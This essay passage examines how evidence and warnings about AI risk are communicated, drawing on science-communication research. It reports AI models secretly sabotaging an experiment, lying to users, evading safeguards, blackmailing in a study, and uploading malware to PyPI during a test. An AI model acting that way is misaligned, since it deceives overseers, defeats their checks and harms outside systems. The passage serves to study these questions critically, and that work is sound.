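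Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming has repeated some of these mistakes. They cite the CAPTCHA story as one that spread without its context, and say that the transcript is not public, although a redacted version is. They criticise the blackmail study for using a contrived scenario that encouraged the behaviour it reported. They also say that many studies lack comparison conditions, describe models in terms that imply human intentions, and come from a small, close-knit group of researchers who were already worried about AI.

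One of their examples shows why researchers need a comparison condition to find out how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. If researchers tell a model to finish a task no matter what, and also to shut itself down, it may waver between the two. This sounds frightening when it is reported as resistance to shutdown. But a model might waver just as much if someone told it to recommend one dessert and then mentioned that another was better. If models waver equally often in both cases, the shutdown result has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence for a survival instinct.

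Summerfield and colleagues say they want better evidence because the risks of AI might be serious. They don't conclude that AI is safe. They see a use for anecdotes as illustrations, provided that researchers report how often the behaviour occurred and under what conditions.

Defenders of the research can reply that some of the studies claimed only to show that a behaviour was possible, and one case is enough for that. One study that Summerfield and colleagues discuss called its single example an "existence proof". The blackmail study already had the comparison condition and the rates that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. Defenders can also argue that a contrived scenario may be the only way to study a rare and dangerous behaviour before it happens by accident.

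Later work has moved towards what the critics wanted. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) present new cases of models misbehaving in simulations, and ran each scenario 20 times per model. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment it was helping to run and secretly sabotaged it in 11 of the 20 runs. Ten other models never secretly sabotaged it in a combined 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues warn readers not to rank models by these figures, because they had searched for scenarios that produced failures and tailored the details to some models more than others. They consider a single case useful because it gives developers something concrete to measure and guard against.

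Rates can mislead too. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had AI judges score one set of model answers for harmful behaviour in several reasonable ways. The share of answers scored as harmful ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and the cutoff. They argue that the evidence a study needs depends on what it claims, and that claiming a model did something requires less evidence than claiming why it did it.

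None of these laboratory studies can show how often models scheme in everyday use. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to find out in *Scheming in the wild* by collecting 183,420 conversations and screenshots posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. They identified 698 incidents related to scheming, such as models lying to users or evading safeguards, none of them catastrophic. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

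The 698 incidents make up about 0.4% of the posts, but that isn't the rate at which AI systems scheme. The researchers searched for posts that used words associated with scheming, and people rarely post a screenshot of a model doing what they asked. Only the AI companies also have records of the uneventful conversations. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies. METR wants the companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

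## Telling such stories honestly

An insider who wants a warning to spread has reasons to leave out the details that would let other people judge it. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this conflict to *Discover* magazine in 1989. Scientists, he said, promise to tell the whole truth, with every doubt and caveat, but they also want to prevent disasters, and for that they need public support, which takes publicity. So they have to "offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and say little about any doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that would mean being both.

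For years, critics quoted the part about scary scenarios and usually left out the last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon, writing in a newsletter for physicists, even claimed that Schneider had told scientists to consider stretching the truth, which he had never said. In a reply, Schneider (1996) explained how he tried to resolve the bind. He looked for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. He wrote at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who heard the short version could look up the caveats. He separated the scientific questions, "what can happen" and "what are the odds", from "what to do", which depends on values. When scientists gave a probability, he wanted them to say whether it was objective or subjective and what it was based on.

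The warnings of September 2026 did only some of this. Hubinger gave a probability without explaining how AI might kill everyone. Axios's comparison with a dangerous aircraft expresses urgency well, but it hides the uncertainty, because aircraft makers have crash data, which AI developers lack.

### The case for vivid warnings and the case against

People who defend vivid warnings can argue that a precaution is worth taking when the chance of disaster is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. A $1,000 precaution against a $5,000 loss is worth taking if the chance of that loss is above 20%. If the loss is a thousand times the cost, the threshold falls to 0.1%. So a person can think extinction unlikely and still think it deserves urgent attention. For years, AI researchers had put the chance of extinction at 5% in surveys, yet few voters made AI a priority.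 On this view, a vivid story only corrects for the public's neglect.

Refusing to tell stories also has drawbacks. Dahlstrom (2014), in *Using narratives and storytelling to communicate science with nonexpert audiences*, points out that most people get their science from mass media, which prefer stories about individuals. Experts who avoid stories leave storytelling to people with fewer scruples. Some writers on climate change go further and argue that scientists who keep quiet about extreme but possible outcomes are failing an ethical duty, according to an essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre.

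The rule about precautions, though, applies only once people have a probability, so it doesn't justify raising that probability with a well-chosen picture. Applying the rule also requires knowing the losses from the precaution. Nobody knows how large those would be for a temporary ban on improving AI models, including the medical and scientific benefits it might delay.

The best argument against dramatic warnings doesn't depend on the danger being small, though opponents often sound as if they think it is. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction will need the public's trust later, when the evidence may be stronger and the decisions harder. A vague or exaggerated story erodes that trust and makes the next warning less effective. A frightening story can also serve as advertising for AI companies.

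Edward Maibach, who studies public opinion on climate change, said in an interview quoted in Discover's *Another Reason for Climate Paralysis* that people turn away from fear unless they can do something to reduce the threat. Discover's *Cautionary Advice for Climate Communicators* warns that messages usually fail when people feel manipulated. These are expert opinions, and the experimental evidence is more favourable to using fear. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled studies of about 27,000 people and found that frightening messages changed attitudes and behaviour on average, more so when they told people what to do. Most of those messages concerned health, and individuals can do more about their own health, for example by quitting smoking, than about the regulation of AI companies.

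Playing down a danger can be just as dishonest. The climate science blog RealClimate describes a "reverse double ethical bind", in which scientists may soften the worst cases because they think people need hope to act. If Coxon is right that executives voice more fear in private than in public, they may be in this position, though they also have commercial reasons to sound calm.

Experiments offer little support for the objection that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. The claim that such warnings wear out the public's attention needs a closer look.

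### Does crying wolf wear people out?

Weather forecasters are the obvious people to study, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, with no tornado touching down in the warned area.

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested the effect of false alarms in a laboratory. The 354 students in the analysis each ran an imaginary company that kept roads free of ice for 60 nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000. Most students got advice from a computer aid, which recommended salt whenever the chance of freezing reached a threshold. LeClerc varied the threshold between groups, so some got many more false alarms than others. Some students also saw the chance of freezing.

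It froze on 18 of the 60 nights. The last two columns of the results table give the average expected cost per night of a student's decisions, calculated from the chance of freezing so that lucky guesses don't count.

| Aid advises salt when the chance of freezing is at least | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Freezes missed | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
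| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who heard the most false alarms trusted the forecasts least and made the worst decisions. But reducing false alarms helped only up to a point. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no reliable effect. The aid with a 40% threshold missed 11 of the 18 freezes, and its advice did not affect how often students salted. Showing students the probability improved their decisions at every threshold, made them slightly more trusting and led them to follow the advice more often.

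PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reports that the researchers considered the cry-wolf effect moderate and thought false alarms might be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings. Their experiment varied the share of false alarms only from 53% to 68%, so it can't show what happens when someone is wrong 99 times out of 100.

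Studies of real warnings disagree about whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Most older research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no such cry-wolf effect, according to Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. But when Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 onwards in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, they found more deaths and injuries in places with more false alarms.

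Trainor and colleagues asked people what they did during a tornado warning in the past month. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter, although the actual false-alarm rate did not predict how common they thought false alarms were. But *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which surveyed 4,162 people in the American South-East, found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025), in *Weathering Climate Change*, found that farmers in an experiment thought a forecast was less accurate after false alarms.

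An anecdote can make the harm from false alarms look much greater. In Carnation, Washington, a warning siren went off by mistake so often that residents stopped leaving. The mayor told Nautilus, in *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, about driving to the evacuation site after each alarm and finding that "nobody's coming up". Carnation's false alarms came from one siren that gave a plain instruction to leave. The wider evidence suggests that false alarms do some harm, but usually less than they did in Carnation.

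Failing to warn can draw more criticism than a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that people later judged an evacuation justified even though the volcano never fully erupted, while the failure to warn before Colombia's Nevado del Ruiz erupted drew lasting criticism.

### A warning that can survive being wrong

A tornado warning expires within the hour, and people can look outside to check it, but warnings about AI rarely end so clearly. Coxon's thread mentioned the end of the decade. If everyone is alive in 2031, many listeners will count that as a false alarm, even though a danger that "could" happen might not.

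A warning is easier to judge fairly if it includes a probability. Suppose an insider puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 10%, a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, and a reader thinks each is equally likely to be right. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of 90% if the insider is right and 99.9% if the sceptic is. After ten such years, the odds in the insider's favour fall from 1 to 0.900 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.9, so the reader's confidence in the insider should drop only from 50% to 47%. If the insider had said 90%, the odds would fall to about 0.1 and the reader's confidence to 9%.

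The experiment in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* gives some evidence that people reason a little like this. Forecasts that gave probabilities led more people to take precautions than recommendations alone, because the recommendations' false certainty made them more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Combining the two captured most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the forecasters turned risks into recommendations did not substitute for giving the risks.

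Stating a probability can lead people to take too little precaution. In an earlier version of the salt experiment, LeClerc found that when the chance of freezing was between about 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, although salting was the better choice. Someone told the chance of a disaster is 10% may likewise take that to mean "probably not". Doctors sometimes avoid this problem by comparing a small risk with a smaller one, for example by saying that smoking makes lung cancer about six times as likely. But such comparisons can make people too cautious, and extinction has no normal rate to compare with. An insider could instead say what precautions would be worth taking at 10%, which keeps the number and shows why it matters.

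### What a story is for, and whom it represents

An insider with accurate probabilities still has to decide whether it is right to use a story to make people care about them. Dahlstrom and Ho (2012), in *Ethical Considerations of Using Narrative to Communicate Science*, suggest first asking whether the story is meant to help the audience understand an issue or to persuade them to take a side. Stories persuade partly because they imply what is right and wrong without arguing for it, which leaves listeners with less to argue against. They persuade less when listeners notice the attempt, so Dahlstrom and Ho ask whether it is ethical to use a technique that depends on staying hidden. Stories meant to help people understand don't raise this problem, because they work just as well when everyone knows their purpose.

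Persuasion can still be justified. Dahlstrom and Ho borrow a distinction from Roger Pielke, who studies science policy. In "tornado politics", everyone wants the same thing and needs to know how to get it. In "abortion politics", people disagree about values, and science can't settle the matter. Persuasion is easier to defend in the first case. AI extinction mixes the two, because almost everyone wants to avoid it, but people disagree about whether the danger is real and how much they would give up to be safe from it.

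An insider who quits and calls for a ban is at least open about the aim. Pielke accepts that scientists may campaign for a policy, but objects when they pretend that the science alone requires it. The ethics of arranging publicity are less clear. Dahlstrom and Ho cite a 1963 American broadcasting rule that "listeners are entitled to know by whom they are being persuaded". Arranging a newspaper story before a resignation is normal practice, but the person resigning could easily mention it, along with any campaign groups that helped.

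A story can be true in every detail and still mislead, because listeners treat the person in it as typical. Dahlstrom and Ho give the example of a true story about someone who refused a vaccine and caught polio, which describes the worst case and not what usually happens to people who refuse. In 1994 Rhonda Gibson and Dolf Zillmann gave people news reports about carjacking with either mild or extreme examples. Readers of the extreme examples thought carjacking was a more serious problem, and exact figures on how rare such cases were did little to correct this. An honest storyteller can avoid misleading people by choosing a typical case or saying plainly that the case is unusual.

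Fiction can be accurate in this sense. Dahlstrom and Ho point out that an invented character living with higher sea levels may give a better idea of the future than a true story about the scientist who predicted them. An invented story about an escaping AI could do the same for AI risk if the teller labels it as fiction. Colonel Hamilton's drone story was a thought experiment that the audience mistook for a real event. The label matters for honesty, though it does little to weaken a story's influence.

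Some scientists would rather not tell stories at all. *Five rules for evidence communication*, which Michael Blastland, David Spiegelhalter and three colleagues published in *Nature* in 2020, is the best-known statement of a stricter approach. Its rules, as listed by Freiberger and Thomas in *Be clear, be trustworthy* (2023), are to inform without trying to persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and warn people about misinformation in advance. In *No attempts at persuasion, just plain honest information*, Egger prefers these rules to older advice that scientists should learn to tell better stories, and thinks researchers lose trust when they seem to be on a mission.

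Insiders who resign are almost always promoting a cause, so the rule against persuading is the hardest for them to follow. They can still follow the other four. An insider can ask for a ban and also disclose uncertainty and say how good the evidence is, as long as the request is kept separate so that readers can see where the evidence ends.

### What weakens the pull of an anecdote

Researchers have tested ways to keep a single case from outweighing the statistics. Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005), in *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, asked prospective jurors in Philadelphia and travellers at Detroit's airport to imagine having angina. Participants read cure rates and patients' stories, then chose between bypass surgery, which had the higher cure rate, and a less invasive procedure. The mix of successes and failures in the stories matched the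 cure rates in only some versions.

When the cure rates appeared in ordinary sentences, 41% of participants chose bypass surgery after representative stories and only 20% after unrepresentative ones. Other participants saw the rates as a pictograph, a drawing with one small figure per patient, and took a short quiz about them. Of these, 38% chose surgery after representative stories and 44% after unrepresentative ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a second study, the drawing raised the share choosing surgery from 27% to 40%, while a quiz made no difference.

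*The impact of anecdotal information on medical decision-making* (Jaramillo, Horne and Goldwater, 2019) reports an anecdote whose effect was harder to counter. Participants read that vitamin B-12 injections had relieved headaches in 87.3% of 1,000 patients. Some then read about Jamie, one of those patients, whose headaches continued. The statistic already counted Jamie's case, so the story added no information, but it made people think the treatment was much less effective. In an experiment with 1,539 people, a drawing of 100 patients with Jamie circled raised confidence in the treatment by about two-thirds as much as Jamie's story lowered it, on the scale the researchers used. But the story lowered confidence just as much with the drawing as without it.

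The study also added a second patient who had recovered, but this did not reliably help, even though both patients' stories came with the statistic. Journalists often do something similar by interviewing one alarmed AI researcher and one calm one. If the finding carries over, this pairing will not reliably bring the audience's beliefs back in line with what most researchers think.

Speakers may worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure, such as an unemployment rate, reduced trust only slightly, while vague words such as "some uncertainty" tended to reduce it more. *Transparent Communication of Evidence Does Not Undermine Public Trust in Evidence* reports that readers trusted messages that gave both sides and admitted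 uncertainty about as much as persuasive ones, and that readers who began neutral or opposed trusted them more. Those readers matter most to an insider who wants to reach people who don't already agree.

All of this comes from subjects with good data. A range of 5% to 20% for the chance of extinction would describe how unsure the speaker feels, and readers might trust it less than a range around the unemployment rate.

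### A model's behaviour, rewritten

The story of the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI could easily go round in this form: "An AI escaped from a test and attacked real computers." Nothing in that sentence is quite false. A tester who wanted to be fair could write this instead:

During a cybersecurity exercise this year, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. We had connected the exercise to the internet by mistake. I'm relying on our company's own review, which included the records of what the model did. We then reran the same situation many times. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference. When we told the model outright, it mostly stopped and never repeated the upload, though in 22% of those runs it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.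 We know of four cases in which our models broke into real systems. We searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, but we don't know how many of those gave a model the chance to do something similar. I would worry less if outside testers found that new models reliably check whether a target is real, and more if a model attacked after we had told it the target was real.

The facts are Anthropic's, but the tester and the last two sentences are invented. The rewrite makes the frequency an event in the plot. Dahlstrom describes research showing that people learn information better when the story depends on it. People also remember stories better than statistics, and a number in the plot may share that advantage. The 22% is easier to grasp than four cases in 481 million, because people understand risks better when the denominator is about the size of a group they might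 belong to. A drawing of 100 runs with 22 coloured in would show the rate at a glance.

The rewrite is about 170 words, which is too long for most posts. Schneider's approach would be to link it to a shorter version: "In a test we had wrongly connected to the internet, one of our models uploaded malware that 15 real systems installed. We know of four such break-ins. We don't know how often models would do this given the chance."

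### A resignation, rewritten

An imaginary researcher might make Coxon's main claims like this. Every detail is invented.

> I'm leaving after three years of training language models. I never worked on safety testing. I'm giving up shares in this company, but I still own shares in a rival, which would probably lose value if governments did what I suggest. Since January I have asked 30 colleagues, mostly on my own team, how likely they think it is that AI will cause human extinction within ten years. Eighteen said 10% or more, seven said less, and five wouldn't answer. I didn't choose them at random, and worried people may have been more willing to talk. Two executives told me separately that they were more frightened than they sound in public. They spoke in confidence, so you can't check this and should give it less weight. I haven't seen the company skip a safety test. I expect competition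 to make it do so within two years, but I may be wrong. My own estimate of the chance of extinction is 15%, which is a judgement, not a calculation. I would lower it if outside testers could reliably catch a model that was hiding its abilities, and raise it if companies let models design their successors without anyone checking the results. I think governments should stop companies from improving these models until outside testers can reliably catch that kind of hiding. You can accept everything else I've said and still disagree with this recommendation.

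The count of colleagues is still weak evidence, but a reader can see how weak. The researcher also predicts that the company will skip a test within two years. If it does, the warning gains some credibility long before anyone could know whether extinction will happen, and if it doesn't, the researcher should lose some.

Coxon gave several of these details, such as not having seen Anthropic compromise safety, in interviews that reached far fewer people than the thread. Including them would have made the thread less dramatic and possibly less widely shared. Nobody has tested how much reach a warning loses when it includes caveats.

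### What insiders, journalists and companies can do

An insider does most of the work of telling a story honestly before going public. Only someone who started counting while still employed can give a count of colleagues, and dated notes are much more reliable than memory. Confidentiality agreements limit what people can publish, but rarely stop them from saying what kinds of evidence they are withholding. If part of the story later proves wrong, the insider should say what really happened, because people tend to keep believing the false version after a bare denial.

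Reporters can ask how many times the tester ran the test and what happened in the other runs. They can also check what the speaker did at the company, which would have stopped ABC News from calling Coxon a safety researcher. A reporter who talks to dozens of people inside the AI companies, as Axios did, could ask everyone the same question and publish the tally, including the number who refused to answer. The sample would still be poor, but readers could compare the tally with later ones. When a story uses an extreme case, a drawing of all the cases beside it would probably help more than a quotation from someone on the other side.

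The companies have the information that insiders and reporters lack. They could publish how many opportunities a model had to do harm and how many it took. They could also let an outside pollster ask every employee, anonymously, how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and why. A company might have commercial reasons to want a high or low figure, so the pollster should set the questions in advance and publish the results by seniority and team, whatever they are.
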